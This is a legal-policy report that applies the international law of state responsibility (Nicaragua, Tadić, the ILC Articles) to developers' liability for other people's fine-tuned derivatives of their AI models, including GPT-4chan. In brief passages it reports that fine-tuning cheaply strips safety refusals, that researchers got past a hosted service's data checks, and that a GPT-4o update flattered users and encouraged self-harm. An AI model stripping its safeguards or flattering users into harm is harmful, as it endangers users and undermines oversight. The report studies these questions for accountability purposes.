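# When a model developer is responsible for harm done by other people's fine-tuned versions of its model

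## How models are modified by others, and what it means to attribute conduct

Companies such as Meta, OpenAI and Google train foundation models, which are large AI models that learn from a broad body of data and can be adapted to many tasks. Thousands of firms, researchers and hobbyists adapt them. Most of the results are harmless or useful, such as a chatbot that knows tax law or a model that works well in a language the original handled badly, but some do harm. A person can take a model that its maker trained to refuse certain requests, remove the refusals, and pass the altered version on to people who use it to commit fraud or make sexual images of children. The person who made the change is the obvious one to blame. But that person may be anonymous, in another country, or unable to pay, which raises the question of whether the company that trained the original model should also be held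 responsible.

AI law has only begun to settle when a developer is responsible for harm done by other people's fine-tuned versions of its model. International courts have worked on a similar question since the 1980s, developing tests for when a state is responsible for the acts of groups outside its own forces that it arms, pays or advises. These tests don't bind companies, but they are still useful because the judges had to separate things that are easily confused in an argument about AI: giving someone the means to do harm, telling them to do it, knowing that they will probably do it, and approving of it afterwards.

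In this report, the "original developer" is the organisation that trained the model others start from. A "modifier" is a separate person or organisation that changes that model, and a "derivative" is the changed model.

### What a modifier changes, and what the developer can still do about it

A trained model is, for practical purposes, a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine its output for any input. Training consists of adjusting these numbers. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of data, and it sometimes changes the model's behaviour a lot even though it changes the weights only a little. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), drawing on work by Davidson and colleagues, puts the cost of fine-tuning at typically less than 1% of the cost of the original training. The paper also covers modifications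 that leave the weights unchanged, such as scaffolding, which is ordinary software wrapped around a model so that it can, for instance, act as an autonomous agent.

The refusals that a company trains into a model are stored in the same numerical weights as everything else the model has learned, so fine-tuning can remove them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites a team that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can also unintentionally weaken safeguards, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. The modifier behind a dangerous derivative may therefore be a criminal or a business that never tested for the problem. Williams and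 colleagues observe that modifiers often know little about how the underlying model was developed, while original developers cannot foresee every change that someone might make.

How much the original developer can see, stop or undo depends mostly on where the weights are. If it releases them openly, anyone can download them, run them on their own machines and alter them. People often call such models open source, but Tse and colleagues reserve that term for fuller releases, because most developers withhold the training data and the training process. A developer can open a closed model later, but once it has released the weights it cannot take them back or monitor how people use their copies. It can publish a corrected version, but a derivative gets the correction only if its modifier adopts it.

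In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI ran on its own servers, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) draws this contrast and adds that open models often pass between many parties in several countries, which makes it harder to say who is accountable for a harm.

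A developer can still look through the derivatives that people post on public sites, or try to plant a signal in the weights that identifies later versions, though Tse and colleagues regard such signals as harder to sustain once the weights are released. Researchers are also trying to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, but according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fewer than 100 training examples have been enough to reverse these techniques. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to try, but one skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and post the result for everyone else. The developer's real control over an open model therefore comes before release. Z.AI used some of this control with GLM-5.3. It had vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access, and published the weights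 only after completing its safety evaluations.

A licence adds legal terms to a download but no technical control. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, users must follow Meta's acceptable use policy, and anyone who distributes a modified version must begin its name with "Llama". Meta welcomes fine-tuning, including for languages Llama does not officially support, provided that developers follow the licence and the policy. According to the clause in ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement*, a user who breaks the terms can lose the licence and must then delete the model and stop using it. But Meta cannot delete the model from the user's computer itself, and in most cases it will not know that there is anything to delete.

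With hosted fine-tuning, the customer never receives the model's weights. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer writes and uploads at least ten examples of good answers, picks a base model and starts a training job on OpenAI's servers. The customer then gets an identifier to use in requests to OpenAI. Before anyone can deploy the fine-tuned model, OpenAI tests it in 13 categories of harm, including threats, instructions for self-harm and sexual content involving minors, and blocks it if too many answers fail in any one category. The host can also be a company other than the original developer. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers and, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, screens the training data as well as the model. It does not store that data for the evaluation and keeps only the verdict, "deployable" or "not deployable",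 which would give little evidence to anyone who later wanted to prove what the host knew.

These checks can be evaded. Williams and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own service to fine-tune GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions, and got past the inspection of their data. According to Toh and Jain, after release a host can still monitor use, limit it, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, revoke a customer's access, or discontinue the model. OpenAI is now discontinuing models on a large scale, apparently for commercial reasons. It closed fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026 and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on January 6, 2027. Unlike a developer of open weights, it can also withdraw existing fine-tuned versions, and will do so when it shuts down their base models. Those of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will leave the standard service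 on January 14, 2027.

### Six arrangements between developer and modifier

A developer's relationship to a derivative model involves more than the technical connection. The developer may also have paid for the derivative, ordered it or praised it. Six typical arrangements cover most cases.

1. The stranger. Someone with whom the developer has never dealt downloads open weights and fine-tunes them. The developer does not know that this person exists.

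2. The licensee. A user downloads the weights and accepts a licence that forbids certain uses, then builds a derivative for one of those uses. The developer has said no in advance, and has a legal claim if it can find the user.

3. The hosted customer. A customer fine-tunes the model on the developer's servers. The developer can inspect, test and cut off the derivative, but the customer decides what it is for.

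4. The supported partner. The developer gives money or engineers to an organisation that is building a derivative for its own ends. In its custom models programme, for example, OpenAI assigned a dedicated group of its researchers to work with a customer on training a model for one particular domain.

5. The contractor. The developer writes a specification and pays an outside firm to modify the model accordingly.

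6. The promoted derivative. Someone builds a derivative without the developer's involvement, and the developer afterwards presents it to the public as its own.

Real relationships often combine several of these six types. A supported partner, for example, may also be a hosted customer. Distinguishing the types is still useful because "control" can mean power over the model or power over the modifier's project. A host can switch off a derivative even if it had no part in choosing the derivative's purpose. A developer that hires a contractor has chosen the purpose and perhaps every detail, but it can't switch off leaked copies if the contractor leaks the finished weights.

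### The 2001 Articles on State Responsibility

The International Law Commission is a body of legal experts that the United Nations set up to codify international law. In 2001, after decades of work, it adopted a set of articles on when states are responsible for breaking that law, and the UN General Assembly took note of them that December. The articles are not a treaty, but lawyers treat them as the authoritative statement of the subject. *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) contains the text and the Commission's explanations.

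The Articles have four parts. Part One defines a wrongful act, Part Two covers its consequences (chiefly the duties to stop and to make reparation), Part Three covers who may hold the state to account, and Part Four covers general matters. Treaties and custom set the rules that states must follow, such as those against genocide or those protecting diplomats. Lawyers call these primary rules. The Articles contain secondary rules, which apply when someone alleges that a state has broken a primary rule.

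Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution means treating an act as the state's own. Since a state can act only through people, the law has to determine whose acts count. As a starting rule, a state answers only for its organs of government and for others who act under their direction, instigation or control. Private conduct is not, as such, attributable to the state. The International Law Commission explains that this limit confines responsibility to conduct that engages the state as an organisation, and respects the autonomy of people who act on their own account. It adds that a causal link alone is not enough for attribution.

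Chapter II of Part One lists the cases in which conduct counts as the state's. Most concern officials and bodies with public powers. The important ones for private groups are Article 8, which covers conduct under a state's instructions, direction or control, and Article 11, which covers conduct that a state adopts as its own afterwards. Courts disagree about how much control is enough. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, requires "effective control" of the particular operation, while the criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser "overall control" of the group. Conduct that fits none of the listed cases is not attributed to the state unless there is some special undertaking.

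A state can still be in the wrong when a private group acts alone. In 1923 gunmen on Greek territory killed the chairman and several members of an international commission marking out the Greek-Albanian border. A committee of jurists advised the League of Nations that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it has neglected reasonable measures to prevent the crime or pursue the criminals. The International Law Commission gives the example of private individuals seizing an embassy. The seizure is not the host state's act, but the state is responsible if it failed to take the necessary steps to protect the embassy or win it back.

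When a group causes harm, a claimant can accuse a state of two different things. The first is that the group's act was the state's act, which requires proof of a link between the state and the people who did it. The second is that the state broke a duty of its own, such as a duty to prevent the harm, which requires proof of what the state owed, what it knew and what it could have done. Knowingly aiding another's wrong is a further ground, on which the helper is responsible for the help it gave. Arguments about AI often confuse the first two accusations. "The company made those images" and "the company was careless to release that model" are separate claims, and evidence for one may not support the other.

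### Putting a developer in the place of a state

In this analogy, the original developer corresponds to the state and the modifier to the private group. The starting rule is then that a modifier's conduct is not automatically attributed to the developer. This seems right for a modifier who is a stranger to the developer, and the Commission's point about causation explains why. No derivative could exist without the original model, and if that were enough for attribution, every developer would be responsible for every derivative of its model. The concern for autonomy also applies, because modifiers have their own purposes.

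Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* applies these rules to AI, though not to this question. It distinguishes a state's responsibility for using a military AI system wrongfully from its responsibility for failing to make the system lawful when developing or buying it. It treats responsibility connected with the conduct of other states or private actors as a third category. These distinctions are useful here, but in Boutin's account the responsible party is always a state.

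The plainest limit of the analogy is that the Articles expressly leave aside the responsibility of non-state entities, so nobody can sue an AI company under Article 8. A claimant needs a contract, a statute, or the ordinary law of negligence or defective products, and that law has its own attribution rules, such as an employer's liability for employees. The international tests can suggest which facts ought to matter, but they cannot be the legal basis for a claim.

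Attribution also does not establish responsibility by itself, because Article 2's second condition, a breach of duty, must still be met. If a court treated a contractor's fine-tuning as the developer's own act, the claimant would still have to name a duty that the act broke. Fine-tuning a model to write crude jokes, for example, may be attributable entirely to the developer and still be lawful. States often already have relevant duties under treaties, but whether AI developers have any is frequently disputed.

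The two relationships also differ in substance. A state can use its control of territory, its police and its courts to restrain a private group, but a developer has no such means of restraining someone who has downloaded its weights. But a state that sends rifles to a militia has not usually shaped how the militia thinks, whereas the developer's training still affects whatever the derivative model produces. The analogy therefore tends to overstate the developer's power over the modifier and understate the developer's contribution to the harm. I see no single adjustment that would correct both errors.

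Timing is the hardest part of attributing conduct to a developer. Militia members are present when they burn a village, but a modifier may fine-tune a model in March, post it online and stop working on it in April, while other people go on using the derivative for years. The modifying, the posting and each later use are separate acts, often by separate people, so a test based on control of "the conduct" must specify which act is meant. Article 14, as reproduced in the International Law Commission's *Report on the work of its fifty-third session* (2001), offers some help. Under it, a completed act breaches an obligation at the moment when someone performs it, "even if its effects continue", but the breach of a duty to prevent an event lasts as long as the event does. By analogy, a developer that directed the fine-tuning in March would be responsible for that act, and the later damage would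 be one of its effects. A host that could still switch the derivative off in September, and had a duty to do so, would fail in that duty every day it left the derivative running. If the weights are open, there may be no way to switch the derivative off by then, and any failure by the developer itself would have to be found at the time of release.

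## Nicaragua v. United States (1986): control over the particular operation

In April 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States in the International Court of Justice over a guerrilla war that the United States was helping to fund. The guerrillas, known as the contras, wanted to overthrow the left-wing Sandinista government, and Nicaragua argued that their acts were legally acts of the United States. In *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, decided on June 27, 1986, the court mostly rejected that argument, although American support for the contras went far beyond what an AI company normally gives people who modify its models. The court did hold the United States responsible for many of its own acts. The United States had withdrawn from the case by then, so the judges relied on congressional documents, Nicaragua's witnesses and, cautiously, press reports.

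### What the United States did for the contras

The Court could not find that the United States had created the contras. Small bands, mostly former members of the overthrown Somoza regime's National Guard, were already raiding the border before American help arrived. After that, according to press reports, the force grew from 500 men in December 1981 to 12,000 in November 1983. Congress allowed up to $24 million for the contras in fiscal year 1984, but from October 1984 it permitted only humanitarian aid.

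The Court found that American authorities had "largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organized the FDN", one of the two main contra groups. They also provided supply aircraft, radar coverage and intelligence on Sandinista troop movements. Edgar Chamorro, a former FDN leader, swore that the CIA had chosen or approved the group's leaders, and that it had told the group to spare farms and crops in 1983 and to destroy them in 1984. The Court accepted that American advisers had at least collaborated closely in planning a number of operations, but not that they had devised the whole strategy. Nicaragua's lawyers pointed out that new American money had preceded every offensive. The Court replied that an offensive may have to wait for money even if the donor did not plan it.

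The CIA also wrote a manual on psychological warfare and supplied it to the FDN in 1983. The manual warned against indiscriminate terror but also advised fighters to "neutralize" judges and officials in front of an assembled crowd and to hire professional criminals for particular jobs.

### Why the contras' abuses were not American acts

Nicaragua accused the contras of murder, torture, rape and kidnapping. The Court separately considered two ways in which these could count as acts of the United States.

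Complete dependence concerns the whole relationship between a state and a group. If the group depends entirely on the state and is only its instrument, the law treats the group as part of the state. The state is then responsible for the group's acts even when the group exceeds or disobeys its orders. The Court found that the contras had been this dependent in the first years of American aid. But they kept fighting after Congress stopped the military aid, which suggested that they could survive without it. Dependence also gave the United States only a "potential for control". The US House intelligence committee had concluded in 1983 that cutting off aid was the only control available. The Court required clear evidence that the United States had used this potential to run the force in all fields, and found none.

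Effective control is judged for a particular operation, so a group that is generally independent may still act for a state on one occasion. Nicaragua therefore had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. American participation in financing, training and supplying the contras, choosing their targets and planning their operation was not enough, "even if preponderant or decisive". The judges reasoned that the contras could well have committed such abuses without American control. For instance, an adviser can pick a village as a target without ordering anyone to murder the prisoners. Because the Court did not attribute the abuses to the United States, it did not need to decide whether they had happened.

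Nicaragua met the standard for some other operations. In early 1984, people paid by the CIA laid mines in Nicaraguan ports, on the agency's instructions and under the supervision of American agents. The Court attributed the mining to the United States. It reached the same conclusion about attacks on the port of Corinto and the oil terminal at Puerto Sandino. Chamorro swore that the CIA had told the FDN to claim responsibility for those attacks. The Court did not attribute an air raid on Managua's airport to the United States. According to a press report, the raiders bought their aircraft from the CIA, but there was no evidence that the agency had planned the raid.

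### What the United States answered for itself

The International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own conduct towards Nicaragua, including its help to the contras. The court ruled by twelve votes to three that training, arming, financing and supplying them was unlawful intervention in another state's affairs. Arming and training them also broke the ban on the use of force. Funding alone counted as intervention but did not break that ban.

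The judges decided by fourteen votes to one that the United States had encouraged violations of humanitarian law through the manual, but they did not attribute any resulting violations to it. In finding encouragement, they gave weight to the fact that the people who issued the manual already knew of allegations that the contras were abusing civilians, which made the encouragement likely to work. The CIA even claimed that it had meant the manual to moderate the contras' behavior. The congressional committee had blamed the manual on negligence and poor supervision, but this did not change the finding. The judges did not rely on a second manual, on sabotage, because only newspaper reports linked it to the CIA.

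The choice between these grounds affects how much compensation is owed. The United States had to make reparation for the injury its own breaches caused, and the Court left Nicaragua to prove in a later phase how much injury each breach had caused. If the Court had attributed the contras' conduct to the United States, the claim could have covered every unlawful killing and kidnapping that Nicaragua could prove.

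### Article 8: instructions, direction or control

The International Law Commission drew on this judgment when it drafted Article 8 of *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The article's three links (instructions, direction and control) are alternatives, so a claimant needs to prove only one, but that one must relate to the wrongful conduct. Instructions typically involve people whom a state recruits as auxiliaries while keeping them outside its official structure. For direction or control, the commentary requires that the state directed or controlled the specific operation and that the wrongful conduct was an integral part of it.

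Under the commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to an outsider does not generally take on the risk that the outsider will carry them out unlawfully. If the outsider goes further than the instructions, the state's responsibility depends on whether the extra conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. But if the outsider acted under the state's effective control, the state remains responsible even if the outsider ignored particular instructions, so a written order to act lawfully does not protect a state that is running the operation.

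### The stranger, the licensee and the contractor

A stranger who downloads open weights and fine-tunes them (arrangement 1) is much more independent of the original developer than the contras were of the United States. The developer has given the stranger no instructions. The stranger is also not completely dependent on the developer, because they need nothing more from it once the download is finished. The contras needed fresh supplies, which the United States could withhold.

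The licensee (arrangement 2) has a legal relationship with the developer, but mostly not the kind that supports attribution. The developer permits the licensee to fine-tune for its own purposes without assigning it the work, and a licensee who breaks the terms is hardly the developer's auxiliary. A licence may dictate details such as the derivative's name, but that control is unrelated to the harm. The right to terminate the licence is like Washington's power to cut off aid, but weaker, because a former licensee still has a working copy of the model. The ban on harmful uses adds little to the developer's defence here, since the harm would not be attributed to the developer without it either. The ban also would not help a developer that was in fact running the licensee's project.

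The developer pays and instructs the contractor (arrangement 5), who is therefore the most similar to the people who mined the ports. If the specification calls for a model that will write threats on request, the fine-tuning is, by analogy, the developer's own act.

The case is harder when the specification is lawful. Suppose a developer pays a firm to make its model less reluctant to answer medical questions, and the firm's training data is so crude that the model also explains how to poison someone. The general rule favours the developer, because it asked for something lawful. But the firm was hired to loosen refusals, and a court might well call the extra loosening incidental to that job. If the developer's own engineers supervised the training, the case for effective control is stronger, and a contract term that was ignored in practice would not help the developer. If the firm instead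 secretly keeps a copy of the model and tunes it to write scam emails, it has clearly gone beyond the mission, and the act is attributable only to the firm.

Even where the specification asks for threats, only the fine-tuning is attributable. A later user's threats would need a separate link to the developer.

### GPT-4chan

The best-known early dispute over a harmful derivative falls under arrangement 1. According to The Gradient (2022), Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI. He used a published dataset of posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where many users post racist, antisemitic and misogynist messages. Kilcher named the result GPT-4chan and used it to run bots that posed as people on the same board and wrote more than 30,000 posts over a few days. On June 3, 2022,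 he published a video about the experiment. Anyone could download the model from Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, where it carried a warning against using it without strict limits.

The criticism fell mainly on Kilcher. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page, KCramer wrote, "Someone is responsible for that content, and I think that someone is you." Researchers later condemned Kilcher's conduct in a public statement, which had 360 signatures according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*. EleutherAI does not seem to have responded publicly, and nobody prominent seems to have asked it to.

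Hugging Face took longer to decide. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, joined the discussion that KCramer had opened and called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", but said the company had chosen to keep GPT-4chan available for research, provided that it carried clear warnings and visitors could not run it on the page. By the time he commented, Fortune (2022) reported, people had downloaded the model more than 1,000 times. The company then quickly released a feature for restricting access, applied it to GPT-4chan, and soon afterwards disabled access altogether. By then, The Gradient found, downloads had passed 1,400. One user had already put a copy on the Internet Archive.

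None of this comes near effective control by EleutherAI. Kilcher chose the data, built the bots, picked the forum and decided to release the model. At most, PromptLayer's *gpt-4chan*, a software vendor's listing and a weak source, says that the training followed GPT-J's fine-tuning guidelines. Even if it did, a public guide to fine-tuning is a much weaker link than the CIA's manual, which advised unlawful acts and which the CIA gave to a group it knew was facing allegations of abuse. Since that manual did not make the contras' acts attributable to the United States, a technical guide with no harmful advice can't make Kilcher's project attributable to EleutherAI.

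Kilcher defended GPT-4chan by saying that nobody had shown that it caused any harm GPT-J could not also have caused. The Gradient answered that GPT-4chan was already optimised for hateful text, which saved work for anyone who wanted to build a hate-speech bot. They disagreed about how much the fine-tuning added. If Kilcher was right, GPT-J contributed more to the posts than his critics supposed, but that would still not mean EleutherAI directed them.

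The same test also limits Kilcher's responsibility. The bots' posts were Kilcher's own doing, but Kilcher only supplied GPT-4chan to the people who downloaded it. If one of them had used it to harass someone, a claimant would have needed evidence that Kilcher directed the harassment, not just that he supplied the model.

Hugging Face had more power over the files than EleutherAI or Kilcher's critics did, and it used that power to close its own page for the model. This did not affect copies elsewhere, just as ending military aid did not stop the contras. The company's role is better judged by its own conduct, specifically whether it should have acted sooner.

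For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people who build image models by fine-tuning other people's models. The interviewees reported being unsure how responsibility should be split between those who supply the models and those who modify or use them. On the narrow question of whose act a modification is, the effective control test gives a clearer answer than they seem to have. Under that test, the modification is the modifier's act unless the original developer was directing the work.

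### Whether supplying the indispensable means can amount to control

The International Court of Justice found that, for at least one period, the contras could not have carried out their most important operations without American support. The judges called this finding fundamental but still refused to attribute the contras' abuses to the United States. Under the Court's approach, supplying the means does not in itself amount to control, even when those means are necessary.

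Supplies can, however, give the supplier a means of control. If the United States had told the contras that their next shipment depended on attacking a certain town in a certain way, and they had obeyed, it would have used the supplies to direct that attack. This requires that the recipient continues to need the supplies, that the supplier can stop them, and that the supplier uses this power to decide how the recipient carries out the operation.

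A company that hosts fine-tuning could be in this position if it told a customer to train the model on certain data or lose access, and the customer had no practical alternative. A developer that has released open weights can't make that threat to people who already have them. It could still threaten to withhold something else, such as money or early access to the next model, but its control would then come from that rather than from the released weights.

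Training the original model does not amount to control over a modifier's later project. The training still shapes what a derivative produces, and it can make some uses easier or more likely, but it does not determine the modifier's data, purpose or victims. If the original model was dangerous because of how the developer trained it, a claimant can complain about the training and release directly, without claiming that the developer ran the modifier's project.

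### Whether a developer gains by giving up control

The effective control test seems to create a bad incentive for developers to give up the means of preventing harm. Suppose two companies have equally capable models. One keeps its model on its own servers, inspects customers' training data and refuses to deploy dangerous derivatives. The other publishes its weights and keeps no record of who takes them. If someone uses a derivative for fraud, a claimant might cite the first company's contracts, logs and power to intervene as evidence of control. The second company would look less responsible because it has none of these, even though it chose to give up the ability to intervene.

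The incentive is worst where losing control is itself the danger. In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source software project Drupal, defends open weights but concedes that the strongest argument against releasing them is that nobody can undo the release.

The objection overstates how the test would affect the careful company. Washington's power to stop the aid did not make the contras' acts those of the United States, and by analogy a host's power to switch off a derivative does not make the customer's acts the host's. Screening out dangerous derivatives does not amount to directing the ones that slip through, which would require the host to shape the harmful project itself. Still, lawyers tend to advise clients on what a claimant could allege as well as on what a court would decide, so a host might reasonably worry that every review it carries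 out will later be used as evidence that it was in charge.

More importantly, attribution is only one route to responsibility. *Establishing State Responsibility in the Absence of Effective Government* (Varga, 2020) studies states that have lost control of part of their territory, which makes it unusually relevant to a developer that has lost control of its weights. Such a state may be responsible for complicity, or for failing in its own duty to protect people, even if it has no control over an armed group. But Varga adds that nobody can expect a state to control everything within its borders at all times, so losing control is not automatically a breach.

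Applied to AI, this reply means examining what the developer did while it still had control. Buytaert would give developers duties over training, testing and the decision to release, and would place other duties on those who distribute models, build products with them or deliberately misuse them. A developer that published a dangerous model without adequate tests would then be responsible for publishing it, even if it had no control over the model afterwards. That seems right, and it removes most of the incentive to give up control.

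The judges in 1986 could rely on settled rules against intervention and the use of force, but the duties of AI developers are still disputed and may be narrow. Buytaert would have governments block a release only on clear evidence that it would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. By July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open model was that dangerous. Ordinary fraud and abuse would not meet this standard, so for those harms a claimant would have to show that the developer had failed in some lesser duty, such as testing the model properly before publishing it.

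## Prosecutor v. Tadić (1999): control over a group as a whole

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, for crimes against civilians in the Prijedor district of Bosnia in 1992. The tribunal had power only over individuals, not states, but its judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army had been fighting on behalf of Serbia. In doing so, they gave international law a second, looser test of control.

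Some of the charges were for "grave breaches" of the Geneva Conventions, a class of war crime that exists only in an international conflict. The Yugoslav army had formally withdrawn from Bosnia on May 19, 1992, but the Bosnian Serbs kept fighting the Bosnian government. The war was still international if they were fighting for the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, by then made up of Serbia and Montenegro. Otherwise it had become internal, and those charges failed.

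The Third Geneva Convention covers militias "belonging" to a party to a conflict, but it does not define how much control "belonging" requires. The tribunal's appeals chamber (ICTY, 1999) therefore borrowed the rules on state responsibility. The prosecution had argued that the Nicaragua judgment was irrelevant to a criminal trial. The judges replied that the conditions for acting on a state's behalf must logically be the same in criminal law and in the law of state responsibility. But they declined to follow Nicaragua because they thought it was wrong about organised groups.

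### Why the judges rejected effective control for organised groups

The judges first reasoned that the law attributes some private conduct to states so that governments can't use outsiders for a task and then disown them. They saw no reason why this should always require the same high degree of control. An organised group has a leader, rules and a chain of command, and its members normally act as the group does. A state with authority over the whole group therefore doesn't need to order each operation separately.

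The judges compared a group that a state controls as a whole to the state's own soldiers, for whom the state is responsible even when they disobey orders. In the Youmans case of 1926, a Mexican official had ordered troops to protect some Americans from a mob, but the troops joined the mob and the Americans died. Mexico argued that it was not responsible for soldiers who had broken their orders. The claims commission replied that soldiers who loot or injure people are always disobeying some rule, so if Mexico were right, no state would ever be liable for them.

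The chamber's second argument, which it called decisive, was that other courts had not required effective control for armed groups. For example, a claims tribunal attributed the treatment of Kenneth Yeager and other Americans during the Iranian revolution to Iran without looking for specific instructions. In February 1979, armed men with distinctive armbands had forced the Americans out of their house. They spent three days in a hotel with guards at the exits, and more guards searched them at the airport and took their money. In the Short case, the tribunal refused to attribute an American's departure to Iran, although armed revolutionaries had ordered him to leave. Ayatollah Khomeini had made many anti-American statements, but they were general and did not call for mass expulsions. The ICTY judges explained the different outcomes by saying that Yeager's guards belonged to an organised group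 and the men in Short did not.

### What overall control requires

A state has overall control of an organised armed group if it supports the group, for example with money, training or equipment, and also helps organise, coordinate or plan the group's military activity. The group's wrongful acts then count as the state's, even if the state did not plan every operation, choose the targets or order the abuses.

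Support alone does not make a state responsible for a group's acts. Several states gave money, weapons or bases to the Palestine Liberation Organization and the African National Congress, and the governments fighting those movements did not hold the sponsors responsible for what the movements did. The chamber wanted more evidence of control when the supporting state was operating outside its own territory, but thought the threshold easier to reach when a neighbouring state was using the group to take land.

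The contras are a difficult case under this test. The United States had paid and equipped them and helped plan some of their operations, which seems to satisfy both elements of overall control. Yet the ICTY judges cited the case as an example of aid that did not make the sponsor responsible for the group's acts, and did not say whether the United States would have been responsible under their own test.

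For individuals and unorganised groups, the chamber kept a rule close to effective control. The state must have given specific instructions for the wrongful act, or publicly approved it afterwards. In 1916, men acting at Germany's request set fire to a terminal in New York harbour. Under this rule, general authority over them would not have been enough to make the fire a German act.

The chamber was stricter with states that hire someone for a lawful job. In its example, a government asks a private detective to protect a foreign diplomat, and the detective mistreats the diplomat instead. The judges thought the government could be responsible because it had entrusted the detective with the task. The International Law Commission's later commentary on Article 8 starts from the opposite view, that a state which gives lawful instructions is not responsible if they are carried out unlawfully. If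 a contractor's crude training data makes a medical model explain how to poison someone (arrangement 5), the Commission's rule tends to protect the developer that ordered the work, whereas the detective example suggests that the developer is responsible.

### The rejection in 2007 and the dispute over the precedents

The appeals chamber found that Serbia and Montenegro had exercised overall control over the Bosnian Serb forces. Bosnia, which had been suing over genocide in the Bosnian war since 1993, later cited the Tadić judgment, but the International Court of Justice (2007) refused to apply the overall control test. The court noted that the criminal tribunal had no power over states and had not needed to settle a question of state responsibility. It said the test might be suitable for deciding whether a conflict was international, without taking a position on that point, but that deciding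 whether a state was responsible did not logically require the same test.

The International Court of Justice objected to the overall control test mainly because a state is responsible only for its own conduct, meaning the conduct of people who act on its behalf. The Court said the test stretched this connection "almost to breaking point", because a state could be responsible for an act it had neither ordered nor directed. The Court also refused to relax the rule for a crime as serious as genocide. One judge disagreed in an opinion attached to the judgment, and preferred overall control where the state and the group share the aim of committing international crimes.

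Antonio Cassese, one of the appeal judges in Tadić, defended the test later in 2007 in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*. He argued that the Court's reasoning was circular. In 1986 it had announced the effective control test without citing any practice of states or courts. The International Law Commission then relied on that judgment when it drafted Article 8, and in 2007 the Court cited Article 8 as evidence of customary law. Cassese also thought that a stricter rule for individuals made sense, because a person acting alone could easily try to shift the blame by claiming to work for a government. When a state both supports a hierarchical group and helps to coordinate it, it is reasonable to assume that the state has a say in what the group does.

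Marko Milanović (2006) had criticized the precedents behind Tadić before the Court ruled. According to Cassese, Milanović argued that Yeager was about a state letting private people exercise its governmental powers, which requires no proof of control. He also argued that Loizidou v. Turkey, a human rights case the chamber also cited, was about jurisdiction, not attribution. Cassese replied that the Yeager tribunal had in substance found that Iran controlled the guards, and that a human rights court cannot decide which state has jurisdiction over the victims without also deciding which state is responsible for the violation.

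Milanović is more convincing on the precedents. In Yeager, the guards at the airport were doing the work of customs and immigration officers. The passages the ICTY quoted say that they were acting for the new government "or at least exercised elements of governmental authority", so control may not have decided the case. Another of the chamber's precedents, a German judgment against Jorgić, was about whether the Bosnian conflict was international, the only question for which the Court was willing to accept the test. But Cassese's criticism of the Court is also valid, because neither of its judgments showed that practice supported effective control for organised groups.

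The Court's view carries more weight in disputes between states, but neither test binds an AI company, so the reasons for each test matter more here than the precedents. The best reason for the Tadić test is that someone who helps to run an organisation shouldn't be able to avoid responsibility by leaving the details to others. The best reason for the Court's test is that a person can help to run an organisation without being responsible for every act within it.

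### The European Court and control over territory

The European Court of Human Rights uses similar language about control, often for a different purpose. European states must secure human rights to everyone within their jurisdiction, so when the victim was abroad, the court first has to decide whether the state had jurisdiction there. Rikhof and Cocan (2019), in *Control in International Law*, distinguish this use of control from its use in the law of state responsibility, where it links a state to the acts of a group.

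Loizidou (1996) concerned a woman who could not reach her property in northern Cyprus. Turkey blamed the local administration, which only Turkey recognised as a state. The court pointed to the large number of Turkish troops there and found that Turkey had "effective overall control" of the area. This made Turkey responsible for the local administration's policies, and the court did not need to decide whether Turkey controlled them in detail. Even Cassese conceded that the court had inferred control over the authorities from control over the area.

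The European Court of Human Rights' latest major ruling on the subject, *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), separates the two questions more clearly. It deals with jurisdiction first, then attribution in its own part. The case, heard by a Grand Chamber of seventeen judges, covered eight years of violence in Ukraine, including the shooting down of flight MH17. In 2023, according to UHHRU, a Ukrainian human rights organisation, the court had already held that the occupied parts of Donbas were under Russian jurisdiction from May 2014 until at least January 2022. The 2025 judgment extended Russian jurisdiction to military attacks on places that Russia did not effectively control. An earlier case against Russia over Georgia had excluded the active phase of fighting from Russian jurisdiction, according to Strasbourg Observers (2025), a blog about the court.

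The judges attributed the acts of the armed separatists in Donetsk and Luhansk to Russia. According to JURIST's *Dismantling the Chaos Exception* (2025), this finding rested on the separatists' complete military, political and economic dependence on Russia from May 11, 2014. That sounds closer to the International Court's complete dependence test than to the overall control test, so the ruling only weakly supports Tadić.

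### The hosted customer

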